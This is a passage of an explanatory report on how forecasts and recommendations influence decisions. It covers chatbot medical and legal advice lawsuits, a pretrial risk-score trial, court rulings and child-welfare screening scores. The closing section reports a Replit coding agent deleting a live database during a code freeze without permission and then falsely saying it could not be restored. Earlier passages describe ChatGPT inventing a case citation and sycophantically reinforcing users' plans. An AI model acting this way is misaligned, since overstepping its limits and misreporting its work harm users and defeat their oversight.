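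According to both complaints, OpenAI changed its policies on 29 October 2025 to bar users from seeking tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. (National Law Review dates the change to October 2024.) If the complaints' date is right, the change came after Winters's embolism and most of Dela Torre's known filings. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which invites people to upload their medical records. According to Legal Newsline, Winters wants the court to suspend it until independent auditors certify its safety, and to require automatic prompts to seek emergency care.

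### Chat logs as evidence

A chatbot user may have a timestamped record of every word, while most patients have only their memory of what a doctor told them. A complete log can show which symptoms Winters reported, whether ChatGPT told him to seek medical care and who first suggested staying at home. It would also correct imprecise accounts. Winters's lawyers date the message about further episodes to a couple of weeks before the embolism, but The Next Web's account could leave a reader thinking it came only hours before.

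His lawyers chose the messages they quote from several hundred. They also graphed how his use of ChatGPT changed and how often it told him to see a professional, though a different reader might disagree about which messages count as such reminders. OpenAI could search the same log for mentions of a doctor and would find some. ChatGPT suggested a neurologist in passing, and it wrote that certain drugs might help with "a skilled provider".

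In a chat log, the user and the chatbot also influence each other. GPT-4o was known for agreeing with its users, and OpenAI admitted that one version had become too supportive and disingenuous. Dela Torre asked whether her lawyer was gaslighting her, a question that invites a yes. Winters's lawyers write that ChatGPT praised his idea of withdrawing from other people, so the idea seems to have been his. On 14 July, when he was in hospital, ChatGPT supported a plan to recover at home instead of entering the rehabilitation programme his doctors recommended. These exchanges are good evidence that ChatGPT reinforced Winters's wishes, but weaker evidence that it caused them.

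The log can't establish what Winters would have done after a different answer, but it allows a partial test. In October 2024 ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider about his thigh. If his medical records show that he did, and that he followed other similar advice, he would probably have followed a clear instruction in June to see a doctor. If he ignored such advice every time, the wrong answers probably mattered less. ChatGPT also advised him on taking hydroxyzine, nortriptyline and Lexapro, all prescription drugs in the United States. A clinician who prescribed any of them that summer might remember what Winters reported and whether he asked for an appointment.

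A court could guard against hindsight by asking doctors who don't know about the embolism to read the log up to a given date and write down the advice they would have given. Running the same messages through a current chatbot would be less useful because OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's answers also drew on details it had stored about Winters from earlier conversations.

Nippon has less evidence. It infers that ChatGPT wrote Dela Torre's filings partly from their tone and layout, including scales-of-justice icons beside the headings. It also found a citation to a 2013 federal decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that doesn't exist. When asked about the case, ChatGPT responded as if it existed and gave the same citation. (The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a case of that name in 2011, about an arbitration clause, so ChatGPT may have garbled a real one.) This is fairly strong evidence that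 she used ChatGPT for that document, but weak evidence about the other 87. It doesn't show whether she asked for a motion or ChatGPT suggested one.

### Trials with members of the public

Individual lawsuits can't show how chatbots affect people in general. Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally choose (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Participants read descriptions of medical problems, then said what the cause might be and how urgently the patient needed care.

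The chatbots did much better alone than with people:

| | Chatbots alone (average) | People using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than those who used their normal sources. Some left out important symptoms and others didn't take up a correct suggestion, so wrong forecasts were only part of the problem. The chatbots themselves also scored poorly on urgency. Winters needed to know how urgent his illness was, since he could have gone to hospital without knowing its name.

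Without ChatGPT, Winters would probably have gone back to searching the internet, as he had done since 2022. In the trial, the average participant decided about as well by searching as with a chatbot, which doesn't support the idea that chatbots generally make people's decisions worse. But the average would also stay the same if a chatbot led ten people in 100 to wrongly stay at home and persuaded another ten to get care they would have missed. The participants were also judging invented cases in short conversations, whereas Winters had consulted ChatGPT about his own body for a year.

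People also find it hard to recognise bad medical answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people answers from doctors and from GPT-3, a much older model. Participants could not reliably tell the two apart. They rated even the AI's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice.

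The legal evidence is similar but more limited. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 288 people in total, comparing legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. In a separate experiment, participants could tell the two apart better than chance. But participants only had to say whether they would follow the advice, whereas Dela Torre dismissed her lawyer and knew which answer came from a machine. She may have preferred ChatGPT's answer because it agreed with her, which these experiments didn't test. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, but those figures don't show how many of the filings chatbots encouraged.

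Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer product, ChatGPT Health, with 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. Tech Justice Law cites their finding that it missed more than half of the emergencies. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, so the study measures the advice but not what patients would do with it. The same limit applies to GPT-6 Sol's scores on medical examination questions. In the British trial, the chatbots did well when tested alone, but the people using them did not. OpenAI's claim that newer versions are better at spotting when someone needs a doctor therefore has to be tested with people who are deciding whether to see one.

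## Judges shown a pretrial risk score

Neither lawsuit can show what Winters or Dela Torre would have done without ChatGPT. A court system with thousands of similar hearings can better estimate how a prediction affects decisions by giving judges a risk score in some hearings and not in others. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from 2017 to 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues believe it was the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

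### The score and the decision

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a court official called a commissioner (the research papers say "judge") holds a short hearing. The commissioner can release the defendant on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or require cash bail. This decision is an authorisation and doesn't need the defendant's consent. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, and some with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority wants them held, so cash bail isn't the same as detention.

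The Public Safety Assessment is a formula that uses nine factors, consisting of the defendant's age and facts about their criminal history. It does not use race or gender. It rates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second set of rules turns these ratings into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

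The ratings aren't probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration directly. A commissioner who sees a 5 has to decide what chance of a new crime it stands for. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the summary of the trial's final results, reports that defendants with quite different ratings missed court at surprisingly similar rates. A commissioner who thought a defendant rated 6 was far more likely to miss court than one rated 2 would have been misled, much as by an overconfident percentage.

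### What the trial found

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Court staff gave the commissioner a printout only for even-numbered cases. It showed the ratings, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 defendants from the first year, counting only each person's first case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data and also reported how often commissioners agreed with the formula. Their counts give these percentages:

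| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all defendants | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little effect on average, as the first row suggests. It made commissioners harsher towards one group of defendants and more lenient towards the other, and the two shifts cancelled out. The last row is a better measure of the printout's influence. Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the agreement would have occurred without the printout, because commissioners who didn't see the recommendation made the same choice in 69.9% of cases.

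The final results were similar. Among defendants rated 5 for risk of a new crime, the share who got cash bail rose from 42% to 55% when commissioners had the printout. Nearly all of the increase was in bail of $500 or less. But Griffin and colleagues found no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness. About 28% of defendants in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group.

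The county decided to stop randomizing before these results were available. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody. Later cases therefore have no comparison group and can't show what commissioners would have done without the score.

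### Which decisions changed

Because the last digit of a case number is unrelated to the defendant, the two groups were alike on average, and the printout caused any difference in their bail rates beyond chance. But each defendant had only one hearing, with or without the printout, and nobody saw what the commissioner would have decided in the other condition. The trial therefore can't show which defendants got a different decision because of the printout, or exactly how many did.

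Suppose judges detain 30% of defendants when they have a score and 25% when they don't. It's tempting to conclude that the score changed 5% of decisions. That is only the minimum. Here are the two extremes that fit the same rates, per 100 defendants:

| What the judge would do | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detain either way | 25 | 0 |
| Detain only with the score | 5 | 30 |
| Detain only without the score | 0 | 25 |
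| Release either way | 70 | 45 |
| **Decisions changed** | **5** | **55** |

In the right-hand column, the score leads judges to detain 30 people they would have released and release 25 they would have detained. The trial would look the same in both cases. In general, if judges detain a share p₁ with the score and p₀ without it, then

$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; \text{share of decisions changed} \;\le\; \min(p_1 + p_0,\; 2 - p_1 - p_0)$$

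Of the 30 people detained after a judge saw the score, at least five and possibly all 30 would have gone free if the judge had not seen it. A court therefore could not tell from these statistics whether the score more likely than not caused any one person's detention.

In Dane County, the overall bail rates of 25.2% and 25.6% are consistent with the printout having changed anywhere from 0.4% to about 51% of decisions, leaving sampling error aside. Splitting the defendants by the formula's recommendation raises the minimum to about 5% but hardly changes the maximum. The 5% is an average across the two groups. The printout must have changed at least 8.3% of decisions where the formula recommended cash bail and at least 3.4% where it recommended a signature bond. For defendants rated 5 for new crime, the printout could have changed between 13% and 97% of decisions.

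If seeing a recommendation never pushed a commissioner away from it, the minimum is also the exact figure, and the printout changed about 5% of decisions. This assumption seems reasonable in most cases, but a commissioner who distrusts formulas might react against a harsh recommendation and release someone she would otherwise have held on bail.

Commissioners sometimes said how they were using the score. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an attack on his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call", followed the assessment and ordered a signature bond. The score could easily have changed his decision, but he might have ordered the signature bond anyway and mentioned the assessment as support.

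The trial may also have understated the score's influence. The same commissioners handled cases with and without the score, and after hundreds of printouts they could have learned roughly how the formula worked and applied it from memory when no score was shown. Both research teams assume that this spillover didn't happen, and Imai and colleagues found evidence consistent with that.

All of these figures measure the influence of having the score, not the influence of any errors in it.

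### Whether the decisions were better

These decisions are hard to judge for the same reason as forecasts of death in intensive care. If a commissioner requires cash bail, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as an error to give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or to require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Court records show only the first kind of error.

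Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants. In the group whose commissioners had the score, 58 defendants got signature bonds and behaved well, compared with 55 in the other group. Because defendants were assigned randomly, each group contains about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If that number is 75, commissioners imposed unnecessary bail on 17 people in the group with the score and 20 in the group without it. If it is 70, the figures are 12 and 15. In both cases the score prevented three unnecessary bail decisions, although the total number of such decisions is unknown.

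The same calculation for new crimes, using the counts in Imai and colleagues' data, shows that unnecessary bail was about 0.7 percentage points less common with the printout, and signature bonds followed by a new crime were about 1.1 points less common. Chance could easily produce differences that small. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

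They also estimated how the formula would have done alone. No defendant's bail was decided that way, so they could only calculate a range for its errors. The formula recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while commissioners required it for about 25%, and following the formula would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail. Its total error rate for violent crime was also significantly higher than the commissioners'. Llama 3, a language model from 2024 that received the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher and less accurate than the commissioners.

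Which errors matter most is a value judgment. For violent crime, commissioners without the score were clearly better than the formula if one unnecessary bail decision is at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those thresholds, there was no clear difference. The formula was not clearly better at any value Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 100.

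### Sorting defendants by how they would turn out

An average can hide a score that helps with some defendants and harms others. Imai and colleagues looked for this with principal stratification, which groups people by how each would turn out under every possible decision. With two decisions, the groups are:

| Group | On a signature bond | On cash bail | What a helpful score would do |
|---|---|---|---|
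| Safe | Behaves well | Behaves well | Make bail rarer |
| Preventable | Offends | Behaves well | Make bail more common |
| Risky | Offends | Offends | Depends on the costs of detention |

These groups are defined by outcomes, not by whether the score changed the decision. Nobody can tell which group a defendant belongs to, because that would require seeing the same person under both decisions. Researchers can only estimate the size of each group and how the score affected decisions within it, and they need several assumptions to do so.

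The safest assumption is that the printout was provided at random. The second is that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. The lawyers in the printout cases also had the score, so a defendant could have heard about it, but it's hard to see why that would make him skip court. The third is that harsher bail never causes an offence. This rules out a fourth group, people who behave well on a signature bond but offend on cash bail. Imai and colleagues concede that someone who goes into debt to pay bail could belong to this group.

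The last assumption is the weakest. It requires defendants with the same recorded characteristics to have the same average risk, whichever decision the commissioner made. The assumption fails if, for example, commissioners released one of two similar defendants because they heard he had a steady job, and the job wasn't recorded in the data. Without the assumption, the data show only whether the score made bail more or less common in each group, not by how much. Imai and colleagues tested how their results would change if unrecorded facts linked commissioners' decisions to defendants' risk. The results were fairly robust, though those for women became very uncertain.

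The study divided cash bail into amounts up to $1,000 and amounts above it. It estimated that 67% of defendants would attend court without cash bail, 6% would miss court unless given at least the smaller bail, 7% would miss it unless given the larger, and 20% would miss it regardless. The printout had little overall effect in any of these groups. It may have made commissioners more lenient towards women at every risk level and harsher towards men who were more likely to commit a violent crime, but these effects were small and the data preliminary.

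Griffin and colleagues later estimated that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented few offences. Their best guess is that this, along with the formula's weakness at ranking risk, explains why changed decisions didn't lead to changed outcomes. But a defendant in the safe group who has to find $500 because of a high rating still loses something, even though crime statistics don't measure it.

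### Judges who override the score

Commissioners with the printout rejected 48% of the formula's recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of its recommendations for a signature bond. This isn't large-scale automation bias. But overriding a score protects defendants from its errors only if judges can tell which recommendations are wrong.

Most judges seem to be poor at telling when to override the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in an American city from October 2016 onward. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

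This looks like the opposite of the Dane County result, in which commissioners did better than the formula. But the two studies covered different courts and algorithms, and they counted errors differently. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues measured misconduct among the people judges released, whereas the Dane County study also counted unnecessary bail as an error, and the formula often made that error. The studies' findings on overrides are more similar. In cases where the formula recommended cash bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation didn't make commissioners any better at knowing when to reject it.

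Judges may also override a forecast they believe. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests they had other aims. A judge might accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still choose a lighter sentence because the defendant is young. Public safety didn't measurably improve, and incarceration rates didn't fall. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

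A recommendation can influence a judge without changing her view of the risk. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows an official recommendation is less exposed to blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The Dane County printout combined ratings, a recommendation and a criminal history, so the trial can't show which of them influenced the commissioners.

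*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research across several fields, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which is consistent with the Dane County results.

### Loomis and the determinative score

The best-known American ruling on whether a judge may rely on such a score also came from Wisconsin. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a drive-by shooting. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when he refused probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. The developer treated the formula as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that using the tool violated his right to due process.

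The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a risk score but must give independent reasons for the sentence and may not let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this.

Loomis's case therefore turned on whether his sentence would have been the same without a forecast. The judge's account is weak evidence of that, because he was describing a decision he never had to make, after someone had challenged the one he did make, and he had every reason to believe his sentence was sound. Having independent reasons for a decision doesn't prove much either. Dane County's commissioners could have pointed to a police report or a criminal record in almost every case, yet the printout changed at least about one decision in 20.

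As with patients and families, a provisional decision that judges wrote down before seeing the score would be better evidence. But they might then stick to it out of pride, which would reduce the influence the record was meant to measure.

The court was less demanding about the score's accuracy. It noted that Loomis could check the facts about him that went into COMPAS but not how the formula weighted them. It required sentencing judges to receive written warnings, including that the tool compared offenders with a national sample and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Such warnings give a judge reason to be careful but don't indicate whether the forecast is too high or too low.

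### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in a case about credit. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender refused credit to a woman identified as OQ after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the right applies only to a decision about an individual that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

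The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as the law firm Michalsons words it. The referring German court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Without this ruling, a company could avoid the rule on automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

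This test looks at how the lender generally uses the score, so nobody has to reconstruct one loan officer's thinking. It can also detect scores that change few decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 98% of applicants with poor scores, but would have refused 95% of them from their bank statements alone. By the formula above, the score changed between 3% and 7% of those decisions. The bank may still rely heavily on the score, but most of the applicants would fail a test like the one in *Loomis* because the bank would have refused them anyway.

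Dane County's commissioners would probably pass the European test, since they imposed cash bail in only about half of the cases where the formula recommended it. The comparison is hypothetical because the GDPR doesn't govern criminal proceedings, which have separate EU data protection rules. Under Article 22, a borrower, unlike a defendant, can explicitly consent to an automated decision, provided that she can still contest the result and ask for a human to review it.

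## Child-welfare screeners shown miscalculated scores

The Dane County trial varied only whether commissioners saw a risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused wrong scores to be shown to the screeners who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county will investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the screeners followed wrong scores less often than right ones, though nobody had told them which were wrong.

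### What the tool forecasts

When someone calls Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, a screener takes the report and the office decides whether to investigate the family. Like a bail decision, this is an authorisation. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the county must investigate reports of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, but can choose whether to investigate reports of a more general risk of harm. Wrongly dismissing a report can leave a child in danger, and an unnecessary investigation intrudes on a family.

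The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help with those discretionary reports. Its first version contained two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again in that time if it didn't (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). Both used county records on the family, including earlier child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.

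The tool converted each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, each covering 5% of cases, and displayed the highest rank that either model gave any child in the report. A 20 meant that at least one child was in the riskiest 5% on at least one of the two forecasts, but it didn't show how likely foster care was. As with the Dane County ratings, nobody can check the calibration of these ranks directly.

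A foster-care rank of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but staff could dismiss a flagged report if a supervisor approved.

### How the scores went wrong

For each report, the tool queried county databases for the family's history. Some of these queries wrongly returned 0, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the same model produced when rerun later on recalculated inputs.

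They used reports from January 2015 to December 2017, which covers the months before and after the tool arrived. After leaving out reports without a score, reports the county had to investigate and reports on families with open investigations, they had 11,802 reports, containing 27,575 records of individual children. In a longer paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) give counts for 10,946 reports received after the tool's introduction:

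| Displayed score | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53.3% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24.2% |
| Right | 2,458 | 22.5% |

Most errors were small, and only about 10% of cases were off by more than five points. But a small error can remove a flag if the correct rank is close to 18. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 1,958 were missing it. Only 41 reports had a flag by mistake, so the data provide much more evidence about scores that were too low than about false alarms.

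### Decisions with right and wrong scores

Fogliato and colleagues first checked whether the tool influenced decisions. After the tool was introduced, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for reports that qualified for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest. They found no such shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so the tool is the most likely cause.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then compared reports that had similar displayed scores. If screeners had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated the same share of reports whether the score was right or wrong. They didn't, as the results for displayed scores of 11 to 15 show:

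| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Reports investigated | Investigations that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Right or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Screeners evidently had other information that made the reports scored too low look more worrying, and the investigations suggest they were right to worry. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated those reports less often than correctly scored ones only in the highest score range.

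This comparison shows that screeners used more than the score. Testing whether the error changed their decisions requires comparing reports with the same correct score but different displayed scores. Among reports that should have had a flag, screeners investigated about the same share whatever the tool displayed, even when the displayed foster-care rank was more than 12 points too low.

Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison across all scores with a regression. Simplified, their result for the period after the tool's introduction is

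$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta S + 0.53\,L + 0.17\,H + \dots$$

Here p is the chance of an investigation and S is the correct score. L is 1 if the displayed score was too low, and H is 1 if it was too high. The remaining terms adjust for the flags, the month, the screener and the type of allegation. If a correctly scored report had a 50% chance of an investigation, a similar report whose displayed score was too high had a 54% chance, and one whose displayed score was too low had a 63% chance.

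The last figure is strange, because a reassuring score shouldn't make anyone more likely to investigate. Those reports were probably more serious in ways that even the correct score missed. When the county investigated them, the odds that it provided services or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high as for similar reports with correct scores. The fault also wasn't random. It mainly affected families with records, because a query that returns 0 does no damage if the family has no history.

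This could hide harm. For example, screeners might investigate 70 of 100 reports that correctly display a score of 18. Another 100 reports might also deserve an 18 but display a 12, with callers describing worse situations. Screeners might investigate 90 of these if they saw the correct score, but only 75 when they see the wrong one. Researchers would then see more investigations in the wrongly scored group, even though the fault had prevented 15. The Allegheny data show that screeners didn't blindly obey the score, but they don't rule out that the fault changed some decisions.

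The 41 mistaken flags are harder to interpret. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff investigated 57% of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, which suggests they caught some of the mistakes. But Fogliato and colleagues found that wrongly flagged reports tended to be investigated more often than similar reports without a flag, and that those investigations less often led to services. They see a hint of automation bias, though 41 reports are too few to be sure. Screeners might also have doubted a flag but decided it wasn't worth asking a supervisor to overrule it.

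### An accidental fault as an experiment

Researchers couldn't ethically have hidden a child's risk from screeners on purpose, but the scoring fault let them observe trained staff making thousands of decisions about real families, with no experimenter present and no warning that scores might be wrong. By contrast, a physician who reads invented cases for a study may be more suspicious, or may take less care because no patient can be hurt.

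The result is less impressive because the errors were small. If a report should have scored 14 and the tool displayed 12, a screener who trusted the tool completely might have made the same decision with either number. By contrast, the radiologists who followed wrong mammogram ratings faced errors that researchers had deliberately inserted.

The recalculated scores also reflected some information added after the original scores were calculated. The people recorded in a case can change as it develops, for example if the county identifies a different person as the perpetrator. An investigation could therefore add information that raises the recalculated score, making the original look too low and the decision to investigate look perceptive. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the failed queries did.

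People don't always correct accidental errors in the same direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which examined how Maryland judges responded when people had miscalculated the recommended sentences. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, compensated better for scores that were too low. Each group may have resisted the errors whose consequences it feared most, but neither study tested that.

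### How screeners worked with the tool

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed staff in the same office. A caseworker gathered information, assessed the child's risk and safety, and recommended whether to investigate. She ran the tool only after making her recommendation. A supervisor received her report along with the score and made the final decision. The caseworker had therefore formed an opinion before a wrong score could influence it, but the supervisor might not have.

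Staff weighed the whole report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by members of the research team, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today."

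That habit may explain part of the resistance to wrong scores. A screener who gives old records little weight is less affected by a fault that erases them, even if she never notices the error. But she would also lose some useful information when the score is right, because old records can help predict what happens to a child.

In a more recent study of caseworkers' discussions, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) similarly found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they said it relied too much on historical data and had too little information about the context. If Allegheny's screeners behaved similarly, many of the smaller errors would not have affected their decisions, because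 they would have made the same decisions with the correct scores.

Cheng and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply followed the tool. Their data contained errors, which Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, corrected:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
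|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (estimate) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff kept the tool from widening the racial gap in investigations, but the gap was about the same as before. The tool alone would have produced a larger gap, partly because it would have led to more investigations overall. When Fogliato and colleagues held the number of investigations constant, they estimated that the gap between reports involving Black children and other reports would be 15 points for the tool alone and nine for staff using it.

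It's unclear whether staff or the tool predicted better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and staff using it were right for 46.5%. With corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from this comparison, partly because staff weren't trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool. The worker who dismissed the old prison term wanted to know about the child's situation now, whereas the tool predicted outcomes two years ahead.

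### Conditions for catching errors

Access to independent information probably mattered most. Screeners knew what the caller had said and could check the county's data system, which still held the correct history when the tool had read a 0. The physicians who relied on meaningless drug-sensitivity labels had no patient histories to consult.

Many screeners had also done the job before August 2016, so they knew how to interpret the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examines how closely hotline workers' decisions match the scores at different levels of experience. But agreement alone, like the switch rate in the laboratory experiments, can't show whether newer workers do as well.

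Staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss flagged reports, but they still dismissed about a third of them. The only hint of automation bias came from reports flagged by mistake, where disagreeing took the most effort. This is weak evidence that obstacles to overriding a forecast make its errors more harmful.

The tool displayed a score without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, since a screener could have seen a 0 where she knew there was a history. The list might also have persuaded her that she didn't need to open the records. As far as the published accounts show, staff made up for many wrong scores without discovering that the tool was broken. A county therefore can't count on its screeners to report such a fault, and should regularly compare displayed scores with recalculated ones.

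Nobody varied these conditions separately, so it isn't known which protected the children and families. Researchers could test them on closed cases by inserting errors into the scores and giving only some screeners the full records.

### The tool since 2018

The county introduced a second version in late 2018, which, according to Cheng and colleagues, stopped using data on public benefits and added birth records. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use but says it estimates the likelihood of "experiencing harm". A child can suffer harm without a judge ordering removal, so a screener who confused the two could misread even a correct score.

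Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool's introduction reduced the gaps between Black and White children in both investigations and removals from home, whereas Fogliato and colleagues had earlier found no change in the gap in investigations. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a child-protection algorithm, also found that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Neither study examined the effect of errors in the score.

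*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter article critical of such systems, says that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the tool, open since 2022, has produced no public findings. Any screeners who joined the office after August 2016 have never screened reports there without the tool, so the current screeners may be less able to make up for its errors than those who received the faulty scores.

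## Approving an AI agent's work in software deployment

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the database of an app belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The agent reported that restoring the database was impossible, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded. This was a simpler check than the one available to Allegheny's screeners, who could compare a wrong score with records the tool had misread.

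A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, edits files and runs commands. Its user approves some of these actions and often has only the agent's report of whether they worked.

### The Replit incident

Lemkin was building an app by describing it to an AI agent, a practice called "vibe coding". According to SaaStr, he had spent more than 100 hours on the app when the agent deleted its live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

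He hadn't authorised this. He had declared a code freeze, during which nothing may change, and had told the agent to ask before acting. SaaStr says he warned it eleven times in capital letters not to change the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the same remark just after describing a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. It therefore isn't certain what the warnings were about.

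But Lemkin had let the agent work where it could reach live data. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, and SaaStr says this never occurred to his team. His permission to develop the app was therefore based on a false belief about how Replit worked, but that belief didn't come from a forecast by the agent.

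The agent made its forecast after the deletion, telling Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. He announced the deletion on X on 18 July and wrote on 19 July that the rollback had worked, so he can't have believed the agent for much more than a day. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that in that time he wrote that he would never trust Replit again.

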